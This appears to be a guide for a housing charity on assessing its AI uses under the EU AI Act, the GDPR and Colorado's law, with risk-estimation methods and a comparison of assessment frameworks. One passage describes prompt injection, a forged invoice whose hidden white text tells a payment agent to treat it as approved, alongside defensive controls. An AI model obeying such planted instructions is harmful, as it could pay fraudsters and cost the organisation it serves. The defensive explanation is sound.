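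Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as a lift in a landlord's building. Or its purpose may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes employment decisions and credit scoring. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision.

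Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the charity is unlikely to be able to use this exception for C on the ground that a person still chooses whom to interview. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) reports that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a human makes the final one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard is firmer, saying that human involvement has no effect on the classification because it cannot change the system's purpose. The draft guidelines state that they are not binding (European Commission, 2026), and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. But the Act itself also rules out the exception for any Annex III system that profiles people, which includes software that scores applicants on their likely performance.

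### The dates after the 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were late. The table follows the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot |
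| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material. Providers whose content generators were on sale before August 2026 must also mark the output as artificial. |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III purposes, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The delay for older content generators does not apply to the other transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A charity that launches a chatbot now must comply with those duties from the first day.

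A less visible rule may matter more for C. If a high-risk system is already on the market when its duties begin, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Under the preamble to the amendment, this depends on when the first unit of that type and model was sold in the EU, so the rule also covers later purchases of the same unchanged product. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) takes 2 December 2027 as the cut-off for Annex III systems. The charity's ranking software could thus stay outside the high-risk duties for years. The charity would be unwise to rely on this, because suppliers often redesign AI products and it does not control when they do. The supplier questions therefore cover when the product first went on sale and whether the supplier will announce a redesign.

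The rule is stricter for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. Although the law firm Cooley describes 2030 as a special extended deadline for these systems, the regulation gives the date in its paragraph on systems already on the market. A council that buys a newly released ranking tool in 2028 should therefore not assume it has until 2030 to comply.

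Ireland has begun to set up enforcement. The president signed the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act on 21 July 2026, and a new AI Office coordinates enforcement, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). Fifteen national authorities share the work (The Irish Times, 2026). The charity can ask the AI Office which of them supervises recruitment software.

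### What remains of the AI literacy duty

AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Summaries of the amendment differ on how much of this duty is left. Cooley describes a shift to a duty for the Commission and member states to "support and facilitate" organisations' efforts, but adds that the substance of the obligation remains. Orrick does not include literacy among its eight changes to prioritise. Someone skimming either summary could conclude that employers no longer have to do anything about AI literacy.

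The European Union's text does not support that conclusion. Under the new first paragraph, providers and deployers "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. They must take account of these people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the people on whom the system is used. Under another new sentence, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. A separate paragraph gives the Commission and member states a task of their own, in addition to the employer's duty.

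The charity must therefore still take measures, but it does not have to prove that all 400 employees reached a standard. The duty covers AI systems in every risk class, including the drafting assistant. Because the measures must fit the context, a short briefing might be enough for someone who drafts newsletters, while a recruiter who works with ranked applicants needs to know how such rankings go wrong.

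### Duties that come with a high-risk system

Deployers of high-risk systems have a longer list, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the full duties applied to C, the charity would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use, and make sure that any data it controls is relevant and representative
- give human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
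- monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights, and report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell applicants that it uses the system on them, and tell staff and their representatives before using it on employees, for instance when they apply for promotion.

The second duty requires the overseer to have authority. A junior officer who may read the ranking but must interview the top ten is not overseeing the system. The overseer needs the power to reject the ranking and enough time to read lower-ranked applications.

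Public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists housing and social services among the public services that private entities may provide, so the charity probably qualifies. Its duty would depend on the type of organisation it is, even if the tool has nothing to do with tenants. According to the law firm Freshfields, the duty covers all Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure. A furniture retailer using the same recruitment software would not have to carry out this assessment.

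Article 27 lists the required contents, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the article in its amended form. For C, the charity would describe its hiring process and how it uses the ranking in it, then state how long and how often it will use the software. It would identify the groups likely to be affected, such as older applicants or people who left work to care for a relative, and the specific harm each might suffer. It would also state who oversees the ranking, what happens if the harm occurs and how applicants can complain. The charity must send the results to the supervising authority and update the assessment when the facts change.

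### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The charity is most likely to do this by accident, through the drafting assistant. Suppose a manager pastes sixty CVs into it and asks for the ten best. The supplier sold the assistant for general office work, but the manager is using it for recruitment. If the charity made this its practice, it would arguably have changed the assistant's purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a quality management system, technical documentation and a formal conformity assessment before use. It is unclear whether one employee's experiment is enough to trigger these duties.

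The original supplier must normally give a new provider documents and technical access. Under Article 25, as reproduced by Eduverse, this duty does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Buyers should look for such a clause in the terms of any general assistant. A housing charity cannot realistically do a provider's work, so it needs a clear rule against using the drafting assistant to assess applicants.

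### The data protection impact assessment

The GDPR already applies in full, whatever the AI Act's timetable. Under Article 35, an organisation must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. In the DPIA, the organisation describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them. If a high risk would remain, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts the processing.

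Article 35 of the GDPR expressly requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation uses automated means to evaluate people systematically and extensively, and the results lead to decisions that significantly affect them. Ranking applicants fits that description. For less obvious cases, guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities list nine warning signs, including sensitive data, vulnerable people, large scale and new technology. Processing that shows two of these signs usually needs an assessment.

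The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and having a person sign off on the result may not avoid the restriction. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. If the charity's recruiters read only the top fifth of each ranking, the software would in effect reject 1,200 of the 1,500 applications received each year without anyone opening them. Reading every application and using the ranking only to decide the order is much safer legally, but saves less time.

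According to Freshfields, a DPIA concerns risks from personal data, while a fundamental-rights assessment also covers matters such as access to justice. Since the amendment, the fundamental-rights assessment may include or refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA, so the charity need not write everything twice.

### Colorado's law, for comparison

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law and replaced it on 14 May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months before the EU's rules for recruitment begin. It covers technology that processes personal data to make, guide or assist a consequential decision, if the output materially influences the result. It applies to nonprofits and to organisations of any size, and its fields include employment and housing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from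 DC* (2026). The law would cover a Colorado charity that ranked applicants as in C.

The EU requires some deployers to assess the system before use, while Colorado's law concentrates on people who receive an unfavourable decision. The charity would give a general notice beforehand. After a rejection, it would explain the decision and the software's part in it, and let the applicant request corrections to inaccurate data. According to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), the explanation is due within 30 days and applicants can also request human review. If the charity hired 40 people from 1,500 applications a year and the ranking influenced every result, it would have to explain 1,460 rejections. The attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it. Until 2030, offenders have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

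The sources disagree about enforcement. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, instead reports that the draft rules keep the January date and that the attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants at least a year's delay and objects that the attorney general's statement does not bind him. Mills may be describing a pause that concerned only the earlier law, which has been repealed.

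Federal law might also override Colorado's, which is called preemption. A presidential order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself override a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. On 20 November 2026 Zweifel-Keegan still treated 1 January as the deadline, which suggests that neither had displaced the law by then. An employer in Colorado should prepare for that date and check for a new federal law or court order shortly before it.

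### Classifying the charity's four use cases

The charity can now fill in the last field of its inventory.

| Use case | AI Act class | AI Act duties now | AI Act duties from 2 December 2027 | DPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Drafting assistant | Minimal risk, with transparency duties for some published content | Literacy, labels where required | No more, unless staff use it for a high-risk purpose | Needed if staff enter tenants' sensitive details on a large scale |
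| **B.** Tenants' chatbot | Limited risk | Literacy, telling tenants that it is AI | No more, if it only answers questions | Probably needed |
| **C.** Applicant ranking | High risk | Literacy | Oversight, monitoring, logs, notices and a fundamental-rights assessment, unless the rule on older systems applies | Needed before anyone switches it on |
| **D.** Payment agent | Minimal risk | Literacy | No more | Probably not needed, but the charity should record why |

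For A, the labelling duty covers realistic fake images, audio and video, and AI-written text that the charity publishes to inform people on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The charity's ordinary sign-off for a report on homelessness should meet both conditions.

For B, the provider must make clear to tenants that they are dealing with AI. The charity itself could be the provider if it commissions the chatbot and runs it under its own name. A line at the top of the chat window is easy to add, so the charity needn't wait for a legal opinion on who has the duty. B's class would change if it were used to assess who qualifies for a home. Annex III includes systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to assess eligibility for essential public services, and some housing charities allocate homes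 in cooperation with councils.

D has the greatest power to act but falls into the AI Act's lowest class, because the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a false invoice would mainly cost the charity money. The legal class is therefore a poor guide to the total risk, which the charity has to assess separately.

The number of users is also a poor guide to the legal duties. All 400 employees may eventually use A, and in most cases the charity will have to give them some help learning to use it well. Only a few people in the personnel team would use C, but it affects whether each applicant is considered. While C is switched off, the charity avoids the high-risk duties attached to it. Before switching C back on, even for one vacancy in 2027, the personnel team must complete the DPIA and tell applicants how the ranking uses their data.

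## Assessing the risks of each use

Since the AI Act's classes are a poor guide to how much damage a use could do, the charity assesses the risks of each use case separately, in seven steps:

1. Define the use case.
2. Name the possible harms and who would bear them.
3. Estimate how likely and how severe each harm is without controls.
4. List the controls.
5. Estimate the risk that remains.
6. Compare it with the risk appetite.
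7. Record who accepts it, and until when.

The charity estimates each risk twice, with and without controls, because some risks are small only when a control is in place. For example, false payments may be unlikely only because a finance officer checks every invoice. If the record leaves that out, a later manager may drop the check to save time.

### Defining the use and deciding how closely to look

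The inventory entry supplies most of the definition. The assessor adds how often people will use the system, what happens to its output and how they might use it for something else. ISO (2025), in the final draft of its standard on AI impact assessment, calls this last item reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the developer or provider did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. The charity may design its chatbot (B) to answer questions about repairs and rent dates, but a tenant with a court letter will ask it about eviction, so the assessment has to cover that too.

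Some uses deserve more assessment than others. OCC (2026), the regulator of US national banks, suggests in a guide for its examiners that banks can classify a use by its possible consequences, how much power to act they give the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less. In the guide's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. On that basis, the charity's use D needs a longer assessment than its drafting assistant (A), even if A runs on the more capable model.

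### Eight kinds of harm

A fixed list keeps assessors from stopping at the harm they thought of first.

| Harm | Example at the charity | Who bears it first | A possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | A caseworker pastes the tenant list into a personal account | Tenants | Limits on exporting records |
| False output | A letter cites a housing rule that does not exist | The tenant who relies on it | A check of each fact against its source |
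| Bias | The ranking places people with career gaps lower | Applicants | A comparison of results between groups |
| Attack through inputs | A forged invoice contains hidden instructions to the agent | The charity | Limits on what the agent's login can do |
| Copyright | A newsletter picture closely copies an illustrator's work | The illustrator, then the charity | A ban on asking for a named artist's style |
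| Supplier failure | The chatbot's supplier closes at short notice | Tenants and the housing team | A phone line that staff keep running |
| Loss of skill | New caseworkers never learn to write a difficult letter | Staff, then tenants | Regular practice without the assistant |
| Unwanted action | The agent pays one invoice twice | The charity | A person's approval for each payment |

Staff often leak data because they don't know what a tool does with it. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work and found that few knew much about how it stores and processes what they type. Respondents whose employers had a policy knew more, but they also used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks. A policy may make each use safer but also increase the number of uses. The survey can't show that policies caused either difference, and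 people answered it when ChatGPT's plan for large organisations was five months old.

Attacks through inputs, often called prompt injection, place instructions in the material a language model is given to work on. The model receives this material and the user's instructions as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. Suppose a criminal sends the charity an invoice with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to treat the invoice as approved. A finance officer can't see the instruction, but the charity's agent reads it and may follow it. The attacker does not need to break into any system, because the agent opens the file. The US standards agency NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of such attacks and their remedies in November, with a focus on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

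An agent can also do damage when nobody attacks it. It might misread "hold this payment until Friday" as an instruction to pay on Friday. A better model may make fewer such mistakes, but limiting what the agent's login allows it to do reduces the damage from both mistakes and attacks.

AI bias differs from human bias mainly in scale. A prejudiced recruiter affects only the vacancies they handle, but a biased ranking tool applies the same fault to all 1,500 of the charity's applicants. The Australian Government warns that a biased shortlisting system could unfairly reject hundreds of qualified people before anyone notices. To prepare for supplier failure, it advises keeping another way to perform every critical function, so the charity's housing team must keep its phone line when the chatbot opens.

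Staff may infringe copyright by publishing AI output that reproduces someone's protected work, or by uploading a publisher's whole report for the tool to summarise. The charity should also find out whether it would own the copyright in a logo or leaflet that AI produced, since the law may not protect material without enough human authorship.

Loss of skill is harder to observe because it develops slowly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI that detects growths. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed, and writing to tenants is a different skill. The result is still a reason to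 ask whether caseworkers could write a difficult letter when the assistant is down.

### Estimating from past cases

An assessor estimating a likelihood without evidence will probably pick a number that feels right. Past cases are a better starting point, provided the assessor understands what each can support. Most show that a harm can happen and how large it can be, but they rarely show how often it happens, because nobody counts the organisations where nothing went wrong.

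In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. A page linked in the same answer explained that the airline's rules did not allow this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The ruling does not bind an Irish court, but it is a reason not to rely on a correct page elsewhere on the site as a safeguard against chatbot errors. The small sum is a poor guide to severity for a housing charity, since a false eviction deadline can harm a tenant far more than false information about an airfare harms a passenger.

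The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, disclosed in October 2025 that a former contractor had uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT in March. The file had more than 12,000 rows from a programme for people with flood-damaged homes, including names, addresses and some health information. The agency initially estimated that the upload exposed the details of up to 3,000 people. One careless upload can therefore affect thousands of people, and the organisation may need months to work out whom to notify.

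Attackers can also take over an AI tool an organisation has built for itself. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism, Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. A charity is a much less attractive target, so the theft cannot be used to estimate the likelihood for D. It does justify treating an agent's login like a senior employee's, as something an attacker would want to steal.

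The assessors then adjust for their own organisation, and can replace the trustees' rough December estimate for a disclosure. Suppose the staff survey has since found 33 people who use personal AI accounts and can export the full tenant list. If each has a 1% chance of uploading it in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³³, or about 28%. If notices, legal advice and claims cost €48 for each of the 5,000 homes, the loss is €240,000. These inputs are all assumptions, but a colleague can challenge the 33, the 1% or the €48 separately, which is much harder with a single rating such as "medium".

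### Model tests and the error rate of a particular use

The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a measure that seems suited to estimating false output. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

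The 59% covers only the questions Astra did not answer correctly, so it is not the share of all its answers that are wrong. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 50 gives about 30 false answers. A second model that answers only 250 correctly and guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 750 also gives 30. Their hallucination rates differ by a factor of almost fifteen, but a user would receive about the same number of false answers from each.

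Even a model's share of false answers on the test would not show how often it would be wrong at the charity. The test measures general knowledge, while the charity's chatbot would look up repair times in text that a manager has approved. Its errors would come from outdated pages, misunderstood questions and gaps in the approved text. A caseworker may also spot a mistake in a letter before it is sent. The test results are more useful for comparing models, especially where staff will ask for facts without supplying a source.

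To estimate its chatbot's error rate, the charity needs to test the chatbot on its tenants' questions. The trustees have already set a standard of 190 correct answers out of 200, with every eviction question passed to a person. A score of 190 means a 5% error rate in the sample, but with only 200 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 9%. If tenants ask 10,000 questions a year, the charity should expect about 250 to 900 wrong answers.

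The standard for eviction questions is weaker than it looks. If 20 of the 200 questions concern eviction, a chatbot that fails on nearly 14% of such questions would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing them all. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the charity would need the chatbot to pass about 300 eviction questions without a failure. The housing team can write these in a few days, so the trustees should add them to the test before April.

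### How a five-by-five matrix misleads

Many organisations turn their estimates into scores from 1 to 5 and multiply likelihood by severity. The charity might use these bands:

| Score | Likelihood in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under €5,000 |
| 2 | 1–10% | €5,000–50,000 |
| 3 | 10–30% | €50,000–250,000 |
| 4 | 30–70% | €250,000–1m |
| 5 | Over 70% | Over €1m |

The likelihood and loss for the tenant list in a personal account are worked out above. For letters with invented facts, the assessors assume a 90% chance that errors in a year's letters will do enough harm to need putting right, which would cost €45,000 in staff time and compensation. Expected loss is the likelihood multiplied by the loss.

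| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters with invented facts | 90% | €45,000 | 5 × 2 = 10 | €40,500 |
| Tenant records in a personal account | 28% | €240,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | €67,200 |

The letters rank first on the matrix, although the tenant records have an expected loss two-thirds higher. The scores are only ranks, so multiplying them distorts the amounts. A loss of €240,000 is more than five times a loss of €45,000, but its score is only one and a half times as high. The order by expected loss depends on the estimates, however. If a leak of the tenant list cost less than about €145,000, the letters would be the larger risk on both measures.

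The matrix also hides differences within a cell. For example, two risks at the edges of the same 3 × 3 cell can have expected losses of €5,000 (a 10% likelihood of losing €50,000) and €75,000 (a 30% likelihood of losing €250,000).

Cox generalised these criticisms in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. It can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Where frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because decisions based on it may be worse than random ones. Many AI risks follow that pattern. For example, clumsy letters may go out every week, while a large theft may never happen. Cox also proved that in a consistent matrix no cell in the highest class can share an edge with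 a cell in the lowest, since risks just on either side of that edge are almost equal.

People who use matrices reply that the point is to get colleagues to talk about risks. A head of housing who would never read a probability calculation will object when she sees eviction errors in a green square, and the assessors will learn from her objection. This is a good reason to discuss risks using a grid, but a weaker reason to multiply the scores. The charity can keep the grid as a picture and write the estimated percentage chance and loss beside each risk, without using the product of two scores to rank them.

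### Rare disasters and harms to rights

Expected loss can understate a rare risk that would close the organisation. Suppose the assessors estimate a 0.5% chance each year that an attacker uses D to empty an account holding €2 million. The expected loss is €10,000 a year, a quarter of the figure for the letters. But the charity could absorb a bad year of letters, whereas losing €2 million might close it. An average is a reasonable guide for an organisation that can bear the losses in bad years, but a charity that has closed can't recover in later ones. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one such theft in ten years is about 5%.

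The matrix does no better here, with a score of 1 × 5 = 5. The estimate of 0.5% is also the least reliable number in the assessment, because there is no record of how often such agents fail at organisations like the charity. If the true figure were 2%, the expected loss would be four times as large, and nobody could tell which figure was right from a few years without a failure. For disasters, the charity should work out the most it could lose and cap that amount.

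Expected loss also includes only what the charity pays. If the ranking (C) unfairly places thirty applicants at the bottom, most will never learn why they heard nothing, and the charity may lose no money. If the chatbot causes a tenant to miss a court deadline, the tenant may lose their home while the charity pays a modest settlement. Valuing these harms by the compensation the charity is likely to pay would give almost no weight to injuries to people who don't complain.

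Assessors therefore record harms to people separately, in words. They note how serious the harm would be for one person, how many people it could affect, whether it is reversible and whether those affected can object. Harm from eviction advice is severe, may be irreversible and falls on people who often have no lawyer.

### Controls and the risk that remains

The charity introduces two controls for the tenant records. The first is a clear rule against personal accounts, which it assumes, as the trustees did in December, will halve the likelihood from 28% to 14%. For the second, the IT team changes the housing system so that an employee can export only one area of 1,250 homes, which reduces the loss from €240,000 to €60,000. Together, the controls reduce the expected loss by seven-eighths, from €67,200 to €8,400. The matrix score does not change, because 14% and €60,000 still fall in the 3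 × 3 cell, so a manager who judged the controls by the matrix might conclude that they had achieved nothing.

The export limit is the more dependable of the two because it works even when an employee forgets the rule. Likewise, a daily limit set at the bank is more dependable than an instruction to the agent never to pay an unknown account, because it holds even if the forged invoice succeeds in making the model disobey. If the bank caps the agent at €40,000 a day and the finance team reconciles the account every five working days, an attacker can take at most €200,000 before the next reconciliation.

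Assessors tend to overestimate how many errors human reviewers catch. The Victorian court report, for example, passed a manager's review. If two reviewers each catch 90% of errors, they catch 99% together only if they miss errors independently. If the second reviewer trusts the first and skims, the combined rate stays close to 90%. The charity should plant a few errors and count how many its reviewers find before relying on either figure or budgeting for the reviewers' time.

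### Comparing the result with the risk appetite

The trustees don't need a special risk appetite for AI. OCC tells its examiners that banks are not required to define one and that AI changes risks in existing categories, such as operations and compliance. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft guidance in a similar spirit, which aims to express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. The trustees can therefore adapt the limits they already apply to fraud or fire. The charity's limits are assumptions:

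- The expected loss from any one risk stays at or below €10,000 a year.
- No single event can cost more than €500,000, however unlikely it is.
- No AI output can cost a person a home, a job or an entitlement unless a competent member of staff has checked it.

Without controls, D just meets the limit on expected loss and fails the limit on single events by €1.5 million. The results for all four use cases go into a risk register:

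| Risk | Before controls | Main controls | After controls | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts in letters (A) | 90% × €45,000 = €40,500 | Sender checks facts against the file, fixed text for legal notices | 60% × €15,000 = €9,000 | Head of operations accepts |
| Tenant list in a personal account (A) | 28% × €240,000 = €67,200 | Rule on personal accounts, export limit | 14% × €60,000 = €8,400 | Head of operations accepts |
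| False eviction deadline (B) | 20% × €10,000 = €2,000, and a tenant may lose a home | Chatbot passes eviction questions to staff | Unknown until the test | Nobody accepts yet |
| Unfair ranking (C) | No direct cost, but applicants lose a fair chance | Recruiters read every application | Unknown until a test for bias | The ranking stays off |
| Theft through the agent (D) | 0.5% × €2m = €10,000 | Bank limit, weekly reconciliation, named approver | 0.5% × €200,000 = €1,000 | Nobody accepts before the supplier's evidence arrives |

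The false eviction deadline shows why the charity needs a limit that isn't about money. Of the risks priced in the table, it is the most likely to ruin somebody's life but has the lowest expected loss, at €2,000.

The entry for each accepted risk records who accepted it, when, and when the acceptance expires. That person must have the authority to accept a risk of that size, which the charity decides when it assigns approval powers. An owner who wants the tool should not be the only judge of its risks. The entry should also state the evidence behind each number, so that a successor can tell whether a figure of 5% was measured or guessed.

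### NIST's generative AI profile

An organisation can start from a published assessment instrument. Three of these cover much of the same ground but differ in form and in what they leave to the user.

NIST released its Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile on 26 July 2024 as a companion to its broader voluntary framework for AI risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) explains that it covers risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The profile lists twelve:

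- information that helps someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, which is NIST's word for confident false output
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation, where outputs become too alike
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much
- information integrity, such as disinformation
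- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, meaning faults in parts that come from other suppliers.

NIST suggests just over 200 actions for these risks, arranged under the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One action under "measure" is to avoid drawing conclusions about a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. The charity would be doing this if it treated a hallucination rate as its own error rate. The profile has no scoring system or pass mark, and many of the actions suit developers better than a charity that buys software.

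The 2024 edition is still the one to use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists no successor, but notes that the underlying framework is under revision. The profile has no separate category for unwanted actions by agents, so the charity should add one. Anyone looking for updates should also search for "super intelligence", the term the Census Bureau and other federal agencies now have to use for AI. Existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*.

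### ISO/IEC 42005

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 covers how an organisation runs and records an impact assessment. ISO published the 39-page document in May 2025 and sells it for 181 Swiss francs. According to CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the standard is guidance for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and following it does not require certification.

The standard covers effects on individuals, groups and society, which a calculation of the charity's losses leaves out. One of its two main parts covers the process, from timing and responsibilities to approval and review. The other covers the contents of the written assessment: the system and its purpose, the data, the model, where the system is used, the people affected, the benefits and harms, and the measures taken in response. According to ISO's contents list, the annexes include a classification of harms and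 benefits, a guide to combining the assessment with others and a sample template.

CMS adds that assessors should judge how large and how likely each impact is. The organisation sets its own thresholds for "sensitive" uses, which can seriously harm people, and "restricted" uses, which laws, contracts or its own policies limit. It can run a short triage to decide which systems need the full assessment, as long as it writes down what counts as high-risk. This freedom lets a small charity keep the work proportionate, but a careless organisation could set its threshold too high for any system to meet.

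The ISO final draft is most specific about when to reassess. It lists changes in the system's intended use, users, data, type, performance or operating environment, and changes in the law, contracts or internal policies. The organisation should reassess before it makes the change. For B, this means the housing team goes back to the assessors before the chatbot starts answering questions about rent arrears.

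### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment produces a score. Federal departments have had to complete it since April 2019, when the Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Anyone can reuse the assessment under an open licence.

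| Area | Subject | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Project | Reasons for automation, risk profile, legal authority | 10 | 22 |
| 2. System | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| 3. Algorithm | Whether it can explain outputs, whether it learns in use, protected characteristics | 9 | 15 |
| 4. Decision | The administrative decision it makes or supports | 1 | 8 |
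| 5. Impact | Rights, health, income, environment, duration and reversibility | 20 | 52 |
| 6. Data | Personal information, security, bias and accuracy | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **65** | **169** |
| 7. Consultations | Who was consulted, when, and what concerns they raised | 4 | 10 |
| 8. Risk reduction | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | | **41** | **77** |

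If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score. At 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage, determines the impact level:

| Level | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate impact | 26–50% |
| III | High impact | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high impact | 76–100% |

Suppose the charity scores C at 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which is Level III. With 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79%, it receives no deduction. One more mitigation point would bring it to just over 80%, which would reduce the current score to 76.5, or 45%, and move C to Level II. Because a single mitigation answer can change the level, an applicant for approval who is near the boundary has a reason to find one more measure to report.

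The level determines what the department must do, including the type of peer review and how far people must take part in decisions. The department can lower the level only through a new assessment with updated information, not by carrying out those requirements. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before the system goes into production, then publish the final result. They must also update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

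The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score if they don't know the answer to a question. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a measure nobody can confirm earns no points. But on risk questions, a team that knows little about its supplier's data will get a lower risk score than a team that investigated and found a problem. The charity should give unknown risks the highest score until someone finds the answer.

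The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the scoring works for a system that helps manage the employment insurance workload. The system has a raw score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a current score of 30, which puts it at Level I with no peer review required. The department used an earlier version of the tool, so these points are not directly comparable with scores from the current version. One superseded version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and a maximum of 126 points. A score of 30 would be 24% of the maximum on that version but 18% on the current one.

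The three instruments suit different parts of the charity's work:

| | NIST profile | ISO/IEC 42005 | Canada's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Twelve risks and just over 200 suggested actions | Guidance on process and documents | 106 questions with fixed points |
| Result | A list of risks and actions | A written assessment | One of four impact levels |
| Who must use it | Nobody | Nobody | Canadian federal departments |
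| Price | Free | 181 Swiss francs | Free |
| Best use at the charity | Checking the list of harms for A and B | Structuring the assessments of B and C | Testing the assessment of C |

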